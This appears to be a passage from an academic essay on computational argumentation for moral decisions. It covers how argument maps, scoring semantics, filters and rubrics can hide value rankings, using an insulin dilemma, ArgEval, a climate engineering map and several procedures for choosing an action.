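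The researchers tested ArgEval on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system built its maps from four clinical guidelines. In these maps, one objection to surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient is too frail. The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and rules reviewed by an oncologist determined the correct recommendations.

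Dejl and colleagues picked one patient for whom ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For the more intensive course of radiotherapy, they raised the base scores of two objections and lowered those of four supporting arguments. For surgery, the arguments were fine, but the model had failed to classify a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as meeting the conditions of the objections, so they reworded the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract. Across all patients, the share of recommendations that matched the correct labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. The same language model also got 87.8% when it answered directly.

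This demonstration is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the patient and made the corrections themselves, and they started from a version of ArgEval that was only moderately accurate. The 360 patients were every combination of five characteristics. A third of them therefore had a tumour in the thalamus and could benefit from the same rewording, whereas moral disputes are rarely so similar.

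Shared maps also spread mistakes, because any flaw in one affects every case that uses it. Dejl and colleagues suggest that this is why the share of correct recommendations ranged from 44.3% to 88.2% across the sixteen versions of ArgEval they tried.

The insulin correction shows how a user could introduce such a flaw. A general map on whether someone may take another person's medicine in an emergency might include an argument from a spare supply, with a base score of 0.9. If the user adds the objection that a witness may be mistaken, she can make it apply only when the sole evidence of a spare supply is a glimpse from someone who did not read the label. If the next case involves a pharmacist whose records show forty boxes in stock, that condition isn't met, so the program deletes the objection. The claim then scores 0.58 if the other scores are the same.

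If she had instead lowered the general score of the spare supply to 0.27, Hal's result would have been the same 0.48. But the pharmacist's case would also have dropped to 0.48, even though nobody doubts the forty boxes. Someone who checks only Hal's case would find both corrections equally good. Before accepting a change to a shared map, the people who maintain it could rerun the earlier cases and check every answer that changed.

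## How a map can rank values without saying so

The choices that go into a shared map, like later corrections to it, can affect cases that their makers never considered. Some of these choices create a hidden ranking, a priority among values that the map never states and the mapmaker may not have intended. To find out whether a choice ranks values, one can change only that choice, recompute the result, and compare it with what people who rank the values openly would accept.

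### Missing arguments and missing arrows

In the insulin graph, A (Hal will die) and B (the insulin is Carla's) attack each other, C (taking it endangers Carla) attacks A, and D (she has a spare supply) attacks C. Small changes to the graph give these results under Dung's rules:

| Change to the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | {D} | {A, D} and {B, D} |
| Remove D | {B, C} | {B, C} |
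| Delete A's attack on B | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| Remove D and let A attack C | empty | {A} and {B, C} |

Without D, the only position left is that Hal may not take the insulin. People who rank property above life reach the same conclusion from the full graph, but here nobody has ranked anything. The omission is also hard to detect from the map. Bench-Capon and colleagues' algorithm derives a value ranking from a set of accepted arguments. Given the full graph and the set {B, D}, it returns property above life. Given the graph without D and the set {B, C}, it returns no ranking, because every audience accepts that set. *Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, 2018) presents a similar algorithm for preferences between individual arguments, but neither algorithm can recover a reply that the graph doesn't contain.

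Deleting A's attack on B gives {B, D}, which is exactly what an audience accepts if it ranks property above life. But if people who rank life first apply their ranking to the altered graph, B's attack on A fails and nothing attacks B. They therefore accept A, B and D, which means accepting both that Hal may take the insulin and that he may not. This happens because ignoring a one-way attack removes the only record that the two arguments conflict. *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2011) identified this fault in value-based frameworks and related methods. Such a contradiction is a useful warning that an arrow may be missing.

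Researchers disagree about whether every one-way arrow contains a preference. According to Amgoud and Vesic, Souhila Kaci holds that conflict always runs both ways, so a one-way attack must combine a conflict with a judgement that one argument is stronger. Amgoud and Vesic reply that this is true when two arguments rebut each other, but not when one undermines a premise of the other. They also cite a result by Amgoud and Besnard that two-way attacks lead to unsound conclusions when three or more statements conflict only as a group. The insulin case contains three such statements: the insulin is Carla's, nobody may take what belongs to someone else, and Hal may take the insulin. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

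On this account, D's attack on C doesn't rank any values, because D only denies C's premise that Carla has no other insulin. A and B have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other, and a map that shows only one of those attacks implicitly ranks one argument's value above the other's.

C's attack on A is harder to classify because it depends on the principle behind A. If the principle is that anyone may take what he needs to stay alive as long as this endangers nobody else, C denies that the condition holds, and the arrow should run only from C to A. If the principle has no such condition, A and C reach opposite conclusions, and the arrow should run both ways. The choice makes no difference while D is on the map. Without D, adding an arrow from A to C keeps open the position that Hal may take the insulin, as the last row of the table shows. The four-argument graph has only the arrow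 from C to A, so an unstated premise of A puts Carla's safety ahead of Hal's life whenever she has no spare supply.

Even an openly stated ranking needs a rule for applying it. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata's *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* compares three ways to treat an attack on an argument that outranks its attacker. Suppose a map contains only A and C, C attacks A, and someone ranks Hal's life above Carla's, and so A above C. If the method removes the attack, she accepts both arguments. If it reverses the attack, she accepts only A. If it keeps the attack despite her ranking, which is the option the paper introduces, she accepts only C.

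### Scores that look neutral

A numerical map can also hide a ranking in how it divides up the arguments. If a claim has one supporter and one attacker, and all three have a base score of 0.5, the two sides cancel out under DF-QuAD and the claim stays at 0.5. If the mapmaker instead writes the supporter as two arguments, "Hal will die without the insulin" and "The insulin would save Hal's life", each with a score of 0.5, their combined strength is 0.75 and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625. Hal's life now counts for more, even though the two arguments give the same reason.

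How much the repetition matters depends on the semantics. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas for five semantics. The table applies them to the split supporter and to a second case, in which Hal's danger (0.8) supports the claim while Carla's property and her privacy (0.6 each) attack it. The claim starts at 0.5 in both cases.

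| Semantics | Arguments on the same side | Hal's danger written twice | Hal's danger against property and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | combine, with diminishing returns | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Squared DF-QuAD | combine, with diminishing returns | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic energy | add up | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Euler-based | add up | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Euler-based top | only the strongest counts | 0.50 | 0.53 |

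Splitting one objection into several doesn't change the result under the last semantics, but for the same reason, neither does adding a second, separate objection. This is also the only semantics that leaves the claim above 0.5 in the second case. Whether several lesser claims can together outweigh a greater one is a moral question, and anyone who chooses a semantics answers it for every case on the map.

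Giving every argument the same base score favours the side with more arguments, though it may seem the fairest default. In the scored insulin map, where the base scores differed, the claim that Hal may take the insulin ended at 0.58. If every base score is 0.5, the spare supply reduces the danger to Carla only to 0.25. The arguments against the claim then have a combined strength of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the danger to Hal, and the claim falls to 0.44.

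### Filters, value lists and rubrics

Some systems filter considerations before anyone draws an arrow. Kaleido, for example, drops those with low relevance scores. Suppose a similar filter gives A a relevance of 0.95, B 0.9, C 0.7 and D 0.4:

- A threshold of 0.3 keeps all four arguments and leaves two positions open.
- A threshold of 0.5 removes D, so Hal may not take the insulin.
- A threshold of 0.8 removes C as well, and A and B are deadlocked again.

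A developer who raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 to keep maps short would also have decided Hal's case. Such a filter is especially likely to drop replies. A spare supply matters mainly as an answer to C, so a score that compares each item only with the act is likely to understate the spare supply's relevance.

The choice of permitted values can also determine the outcome. If the list contains life but not property, B has no label and the mapmaker may drop it. D then defeats C, nothing else attacks A, and every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin. Adding values can have the opposite effect. If property and privacy are separate values, and each has an argument that conflicts with A, only audiences that rank life above both accept that Hal may take the insulin. They hold two of the six possible rankings, compared with one of two when property was the only other value. These fractions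 depend on which values are listed, so they don't measure levels of support.

A scoring rubric ranks values through the weights of its criteria. The short rubric that illustrated MoReBench's scoring had 11 points in all and no criterion for Carla's ownership of the insulin. If two answers both recognise the two dangers and recommend no threats, but one also explains the spare supply while the other instead mentions whose insulin it is, the first scores 2 points higher.

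| Weight given to ownership | Answer with the spare supply | Answer with ownership |
|---|---|---|
| no criterion | 100 | 82 |
| 1 | 92 | 83 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 79 | 86 |

Which answer scores higher depends on the weight given to a single criterion. The expert who writes the rubric has to choose that weight, and leaving the criterion out sets it to zero. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell which considerations made the difference.

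### Checks on a finished map

Several checks can expose some of these choices. A mapmaker who reports the results for every audience, for instance, doesn't have to pick a ranking of values. But this doesn't reveal what the map omits. In the graph without D, the conclusion that Hal may not take the insulin is objectively acceptable, but only because the map leaves out her spare supply.

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, put the rankings on the map as arguments. "Life ranks above property" attacks B's attack on A, rather than B itself. "Property ranks above life" attacks A's attack on B, and the two rankings attack each other. People can then dispute a ranking like any other argument. In one example, a speaker prefers the BBC's weather forecast to CNN's because the BBC is more trustworthy. Another replies that statistics show CNN to be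 more accurate, and that statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than instinct. Someone could similarly attack "property ranks above life" by arguing that property is valuable only because it helps people to live. Ten values require 90 of these pairwise arguments, far fewer than the number of complete rankings.

Their approach also avoids the opposite mistake of requiring a ranking when the result doesn't depend on one. Every audience accepts Hal's claim in the circle of claims to a single dose, yet earlier dialogue games forced anyone who defended such a claim to commit to a ranking. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's game, Hal's defender can first try "life ranks above property". If the opponent answers "property ranks above life", the defender withdraws the first ranking and uses Carla's claim to defeat Dan's. The opponent can't then object that Hal's claim defeats Carla's, because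 it doesn't under the opponent's own ranking.

For a numerical map, one can vary the scores and report which results hold throughout. Yin and colleagues' method, which they tested on synthetic graphs, shows which links a result is most sensitive to. These checks can reveal that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary 0.6, but they don't expose splitting. If the supporter and the attacker in the splitting example each range from 0.4 to 0.6, the claim's final score ranges from 0.40 to 0.60 with one supporter, and from 0.52 to 0.72 with the supporter written twice. The duplicate makes the result look robust by keeping the claim above 0.5 for all scores in that range.

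Deleting arguments one at a time can also mislead. Naudot and colleagues describe a graph in which two arguments each lower the strength of a claim on their own but raise it together. They propose ways to measure what a whole set of arguments contributes, with which a critic could remove every argument from property at once and see what changes. But none of their measures guarantees that the contributions of separate groups add up to the total change. A statement such as "property accounts for a third of the result" could therefore depend on how someone grouped the arguments.

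Merging duplicates deals with splitting directly. In *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities*, Amgoud and David treat similarity as redundancy and reduce the strength of attackers that resemble one another. A comparable rule for supporters would cancel the effect of stating Hal's danger twice, but it needs a measure of similarity, and people can disagree about that for moral reasons. "Hal will die" and "Hal's children will lose their father" describe one death, but someone who counts the children's grief as a separate harm will see two reasons. The similarity score then determines how much the children's loss counts. The claim ends at 0.50 if the two arguments are merged completely, 0.56 if the rule halves the strength of the second, and 0.625 if they are not merged at all.

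Published criteria for drawing attacks would make it harder to delete an arrow for convenience, because anyone could check each arrow against them. The best example comes from a map that also tries not to rank values at all.

### The climate engineering map

*Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012) maps the dispute about large-scale technical interventions to offset climate change, such as reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Betz and Cacean drew the map from the texts in a bibliography they had compiled, then revised it after presenting it at a symposium and at a workshop in a project of the German research ministry. The map has more than a hundred numbered arguments. Its central thesis is that research into a given technology should begin immediately, and an opposing thesis is that this research should be banned.

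Another thesis is that cutting emissions takes priority over climate engineering. One argument for it in Betz and Cacean's *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering* is that changes in behaviour are easier to reverse than technical interventions. Another is that polluting would be wrong even if someone could later neutralise all the harm, because it expresses a lack of respect.

The book's *Introduction* explains why the map contains no verdict. In a democracy, elected decision-makers should choose the goals of policy, so an adviser on ethics can give only conditional recommendations. If you accept one set of moral assumptions and a certain forecast, an objection fails and the policy should go ahead. If you accept different assumptions and a different forecast, another policy may follow. For Hal and Carla, conditional statements could look like this:

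- If Carla has a spare supply and life ranks above property, Hal may take the insulin.
- If Carla has a spare supply and property ranks above life, he may not take it.
- If Carla has no spare supply and nobody may save himself by endangering someone else, he may not take it.

This format doesn't count or score arguments, so writing Hal's danger twice has no effect. The *Introduction* points out that a thesis with many supporters is not necessarily true, and that an argument can be attacked without being wrong.

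The map also has a rule for drawing arrows. One argument attacks another if its conclusion negates one of the other's premises, and supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises. D attacks C because D's conclusion negates the premise that Carla has no other insulin. A and B have opposite conclusions, but neither conclusion negates a stated premise of the other, so neither argument attacks the other. A mapmaker who followed the rule would instead connect them to two contradictory theses, "Hal may take the insulin" and "Hal may not take the insulin". She then could not remove one half of the conflict and keep the other.

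The rule works only for arguments whose premises are all written out. Betz and Cacean did this for a few selected arguments and sketched the others, so most of the arrows on their map depend on judgement. Supplying the premises takes judgement too. They chose the reading that made each argument as strong as possible, and they acknowledge that no reconstruction is the only correct one.

A later chapter, *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*, shows how to use the map. A reader chooses the claims that matter most to her and works out what else she has to accept or reject. Suppose she wants to develop ways of brightening clouds over the ocean because she thinks it would be more efficient than cutting emissions. She must then reject the thesis that cutting emissions takes priority, all five arguments for that thesis, and three other arguments that assume it. To reject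 an argument, she only has to name a premise she considers false, without giving a reason. The chapter works through four such positions as illustrations and gives none of them special status.

Betz and Cacean also found a ranking that participants in the debate had left unstated. Participants cite side effects that are certain, probable or merely possible, but nobody argues about how to weigh these against one another, even though which arguments people accept depends on that weighting. To give each side effect a score, the mapmaker would have had to invent a weighting. Because the climate map has no scores, readers can decide the weighting themselves.

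Writing a map in conditional statements does little to prevent omissions. A map of the insulin case could contain only the third conditional, and everything on it would be true, but a reader might never learn that Hal's prospects improve if Carla has a spare supply. The climate map has a similar limit, because it draws on published texts. If people in a region at risk of drought have an unpublished objection, it won't appear on the map unless someone raised it at one of the two meetings.

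The definition of a moral argument also excludes some views. The *Introduction* defines moral reasoning as reasoning from an unbiased point of view that considers the interests of everyone involved, so showing that a policy is in one country's interest doesn't yet give a moral reason for it. Someone who thinks a government may put its own citizens first would have to defend that view on impartial grounds before it could appear on the map as a moral argument.

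### Whether any map is neutral

Betz and Cacean call their map neutral because it doesn't show which statements are true, but they concede that it is an interpretation and can never be complete. A critic can use these concessions to argue that a neutral map is impossible, because a mapmaker's choices always rank values. Every mapmaker decides which question to ask, which texts to read, what counts as a moral argument and which missing premises to add. In the insulin case, choices like these changed the result as much as openly ranking life and property did. The critic would add that calling a map neutral only makes its ranking harder to notice.

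The critic is right that every map involves selection, but not every selection ranks values. If a second neighbour also reports that Carla has insulin to spare, leaving that report out of a Dung graph changes nothing as long as D stays in. A choice ranks values only if a different defensible choice would change which moral conclusions people accept, and recomputing the graph with the alternative can often settle whether it would. The critic can fairly reply that a mapmaker can test only the alternatives she has thought of, so even if she shows that one choice is harmless, she can't show that the map contains no hidden ranking.

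Others would grant all this but hold that a stated ranking still differs in kind from a concealed one, because people can contest it. If "life ranks above property" is on the map, someone who disagrees can attack it, recompute and see whether the conclusion changes. Someone who sees only the graph without D has no such statement to attack. She may accept every argument and arrow in it and still reach a conclusion she would reject if she knew about the spare supply.

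This distinction works for arrows, scores, thresholds, formulas and weights, because a mapmaker has to choose them and can write down what she chose. Writing them down isn't always enough, since few people who see a model's score on MoReBench will ever read its thousands of weighted criteria. The distinction doesn't work for omissions, because a mapmaker can't disclose an argument she never thought of.

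The critic is therefore right that nobody can certify a map as neutral. That doesn't make a verdict just as good, because a verdict hides the arrows and weights as well as the omissions. Since a map may not be neutral, other people need to be able to change it. Betz and Cacean describe theirs as preliminary and revised it after hearing from participants at the two meetings. A similar arrangement would help Hal only if someone who knew about Carla's spare supply could add it to the map before he had to decide.

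## Choosing an action when arguments remain in conflict

Hal must decide by morning whether to take Carla's insulin. The four-argument graph leaves him two positions. Under {A, D}, he may take it to save his life, and under {B, D}, he may not because it is hers. He can't act on both, and if he does nothing, he has in effect followed the second. A critic can therefore object that a map only postpones the verdict, since choosing an action eventually requires ranking the arguments.

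The critic is right that acting requires a choice, but choosing an action may require less ranking of the arguments than reaching a verdict does. When the graph also included the argument that Hal must contact Carla, that argument belonged to both positions, so he could act on it without ranking anything. If Hal takes the insulin, the losing argument, B, is still a reason to pay Carla back, which the word "permissible" alone doesn't convey. Several researchers have designed procedures for choosing an action from arguments, and these differ in when they need a priority among the arguments and who has to provide it.

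### Ranking the stakeholders last

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) delay the ranking as long as possible in *The Jiminy Advisor*, which describes a component they designed to advise an autonomous machine. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, which may create obligations, permit exceptions, or define what counts as what. The component applies these norms to the facts the machine has observed, and each chain from facts to a conclusion becomes an argument.

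Their example is a smart speaker that has recorded signs of a serious danger to society. Three stakeholders have norms that apply:

- The law requires the speaker to comply with the law, and requires a company doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
- The user wants the speaker to protect users' privacy, but also to report grave dangers to the authorities.
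- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. Its norms also state that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The component looks for obligations that don't conflict, at up to four levels:

| Level | What the component considers | Positions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | obey the law; protect privacy; collect data without permission |
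| 2 | All the arguments in one graph | collect data and report the danger; protect privacy |
| 3 | New arguments that combine different stakeholders' norms | obey the law and the GDPR, and report; collect data and report; obey the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 4 | Norms that rank the stakeholders | obey the law and the GDPR, and report |

At the third level, the manufacturer's definition of doing business supplies the premise that the GDPR norm needs. The resulting argument conflicts with collecting data without permission, so pooling the norms leaves three positions instead of two. Pooling can also reduce the number of positions. In a variant where the law permits the company not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to follow the GDPR, the third level leaves only the position of obeying the law and reporting the danger, because permissions override obligations in the system.

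The norms at the fourth level depend on the situation. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also outranks the user when there is danger, but the user outranks the law when there is none. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already provided these norms. If a conflict remains even after the fourth level, they suggest letting the machine choose freely, or giving it the obligations from as many compatible positions as possible. They leave open how to choose between such sets of positions.

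The first level also contains a priority. The user's own norms conflict there because the speaker can't both keep the recordings private and report what they contain. Liao and colleagues let privacy attack reporting but not the reverse, so the user's only position at that level is to protect privacy. Arrows in both directions would have given the user two positions, so a one-way arrow like this can hide a ranking of one norm above another.

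Ranking stakeholders is also cruder than ranking values. If Carla's norms outranked Hal's in her own house, her objection to losing the insulin would prevail, but so would her objection to his using her telephone to call an ambulance.

### Defending a choice after every outcome

Hal has to choose before he knows whether Carla has insulin to spare. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson designed hypothetical retrospection for such choices. The person choosing imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether she could still defend what she did. Someone who gives up an apple to toss a coin for a free holiday can defend the toss even if she loses, because she had a good chance of something far better.

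Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into a program. Its inputs are the available actions, the possible outcomes of each action with their probabilities, and one or more moral principles. Each outcome provides an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a different action attacks that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

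- Did the outcome violate a principle that the other outcome did not?
- Was the action more likely to violate that principle than the other action?

If the principle is to produce as much value as possible, the questions are whether the other outcome was better and whether the other action had a higher expected value. The program picks an action whose outcomes are all unattacked. If there is no such action, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes and picks the action with the highest total.

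In the test case, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. All the other students have borrowed the same book. The system can ignore the book or recommend it, which means using the other students' data without their consent. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it, which makes the overall chance of passing 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out their data was used.

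| Value of passing | Value of others finding out | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| 1 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| 1 | −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

The choice changes once the penalty for discovery exceeds 4.8, so whoever sets that number decides the case. Kolker and colleagues accept that exact values are subjective. A user can instead put a harm in a higher class than a benefit, so that no amount of the benefit outweighs it. If discovery is in a higher class than passing, the system ignores the book, however unlikely discovery is.

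In the last version, passing has a value of 1 and a rule forbids the misuse of data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so none is defensible. Ignoring the book is defensible if the student passes but not if the student fails, because recommending it would have given the student a better chance of passing. Ignoring the book therefore scores higher, 0.3 to 0.

The rule takes priority over the student's result because the final step selects an action that might turn out to be defensible over one that is certain to violate some principle. Nobody ranked the rule higher. The insulin case is a more extreme example. Suppose one principle is that nobody should die, and another is that nobody should cause a death by taking what someone else needs. Hal will die if he leaves the insulin, and Carla will die if he takes it and she has no spare supply.

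Leaving the insulin is indefensible under the first principle, since taking it might have saved both of them. Taking it is indefensible under the second principle only if Carla dies. If there is a 90% chance that Carla has a spare supply, taking the insulin scores 0.9 and leaving it scores 0. If the chance is only 10%, taking it still scores higher, at 0.1 to 0, even though it will probably kill her.

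### Comparing objections one person at a time

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues base their procedure on Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an act if people can justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The inputs are the people affected, a list of values, and a score for how strongly the facts of the case bear on each value for each person. The procedure discards reasons that score below a threshold and turns each remaining reason into a separate argument for or against the act. People can object only on their own behalf. Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, but a weaker argument can't defeat a stronger one. The grounded extension then provides the decision.

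In their example, a home assistant has information that someone secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell the person it is now talking to, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy scores 3. The partner's autonomy, which favors telling because the partner could then make better-informed choices, scores 2. The argument from privacy therefore defeats the argument from autonomy, and the assistant keeps the secret. If both had scored 3, the arguments would have defeated each other, and the grounded extension would have contained no decision.

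The scores introduce the priority, because a 3 for one person has to count for more than a 2 for another. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually set the scores or infer them from context. The paper acknowledges that people who set their own scores could exaggerate to win. The alternative is to accept only what everyone's separate reasoning supports, but that can prevent any decision. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the owner's minor objection might block agreement on swerving.

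This method ignores the number of reasons on each side. Under DF-QuAD, Carla's property and privacy (0.6 each) together outweighed Hal's danger (0.8). This method compares his reason with each of hers separately, and his is stronger each time, so he may take the insulin.

Refusing to add reasons up seems right when many small objections compete with a serious one. A broken window, a muddy carpet and eight similar complaints shouldn't outweigh a death, though under DF-QuAD they can. The refusal is harder to accept when the claims are equally serious. Suppose a single dose could save either Hal or five people who each need a fifth of it. All six have the same objection to being left to die, so the arguments defeat one another and the framework doesn't select an action. If each claim has a strength of 0.8, DF-QuAD combines the five into a strength above 0.99 and favours saving the five, as many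 people would. A contractualist could add a rule to save the greater number when claims are equal, but someone would have to decide how close two claims must be to count as equal.

### When the list of options is too short

All of these procedures choose from a fixed list of actions, and a better list might remove the conflict. Hal could wake Carla and ask her, or call an ambulance. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied what happens when people and language models get more options. They used 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 about decisions an AI system might face. Each began with two options, and the researchers added two more:

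- A compromise keeps at least one main aim from each side.
- A reframed option changes the conflict itself, for example by introducing a new principle or a person whom the original options ignored.

People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority's choice counted as the human choice. Fifteen language models judged the same dilemmas.

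| Who wrote the added options | People chose compromise | People chose reframed | Models chose compromise | Models chose reframed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 25.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

In about 60% of the dilemmas, people chose one of the options added to the original pair. Choosing at random would have given 50%, because two of the four options were new. Only the compromises clearly exceeded the 25% expected by chance for each option, with people choosing them more than a third of the time. Both kinds of added option were unpopular in the film-based dilemmas about safety, which are the closest to Hal's situation.

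The dilemmas also suited this test because Choi and colleagues did not assume that the original two options were the only feasible ones. The results therefore can't show how many real conflicts have a way out.

The models' choices varied much more with who had written the additions. They chose an added option in 41% of dilemmas when people had written the additions and in 82% when GPT-5 had. The two groups contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause. But people chose added options at almost the same rate in both groups, which makes it less likely that GPT-5's options were better. A model that both proposes the options and chooses among them might favour its own kind of writing. The instructions also asked models to consider whether an option would help to resolve the conflict. When a neutral prompt replaced these instructions, all twelve retested models chose added options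 less often. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell from 56.0% to 46.3%.

An added option also has to work in practice. In paired comparisons, evaluators generally preferred model-written compromises to human-written ones. GPT-5's compromises won 64.7% of comparisons on how well they balanced the two sides, but only 49.8% on feasibility, where two other models did better. Evaluators judged only the written proposals, which nobody tried to carry out.

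A compromise also requires setting a priority. The prompt for writing compromises called for an explicit rule, such as a threshold or an order of priority. "Take one dose and leave the rest" could save Hal, but somebody has to decide how many doses Carla must have left before he may take one.

### Giving the map to a person

A machine could give the map to a person instead of ranking the values itself. Hal could correct the neighbour's report or add something the mapmaker didn't know, and he would make the choice himself. But he would need time to read the map, and he has a strong interest in the result. Carla might rank the same values differently, so giving the map to Hal rather than to her may already favour one side.

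There is some evidence on how well people use such maps, though not for moral questions. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people an AI system's reasoning as either text or an argument map. Both versions had the same underlying content because the software derived them from one map produced by a language model. On verbal reasoning questions, the graphical version helped people match their trust in the AI to its reliability, especially when the questions were hard, but they found it more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning questions, it made their trust less accurate, but they found it more engaging and helpful.

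Moral arguments are verbal, so the result for verbal questions is more relevant. Still, those maps showed how the AI had reached one answer, whereas a map of Hal's dilemma would set out a dispute. Researchers also couldn't check whether someone's trust was justified, because a moral dispute has no agreed answer to compare it with.

Size is another obstacle. When Wang and colleagues tried an early version with ten people, some complained about the number of nodes and having to drag the map around to read it. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or at most 20 nodes. The climate engineering map has more than a hundred arguments. The finished interface lets users collapse branches and shortens the text in each node. The maker of a moral map would have to choose carefully which branches start collapsed, since a reader in a hurry may never open the one with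 the decisive objection.

People may not look at the arguments at all if a recommendation comes with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants agreed with an AI system's advice 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, and 64% when they said they had not. People who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to consult the evidence, so this doesn't show that the evidence changed their minds. When participants did not use the evidence, they most often relied on the AI's explanation (59% of the time) or its verdict (48%). Researchers could test whether people read more of a moral map, and add more to it, when it comes without a recommendation.

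A machine could also give people less to read by asking only about what remains unsettled. It could work out that D defeats C, then ask whether the neighbour is sure about the box and whether Hal's life takes priority over Carla's property. Answering those questions takes much less time than reading the full map, but the person answering has to trust that the machine has left out nothing important. The machine also needs a default in case nobody answers in time, since in Hal's case waiting means leaving the insulin where it is.
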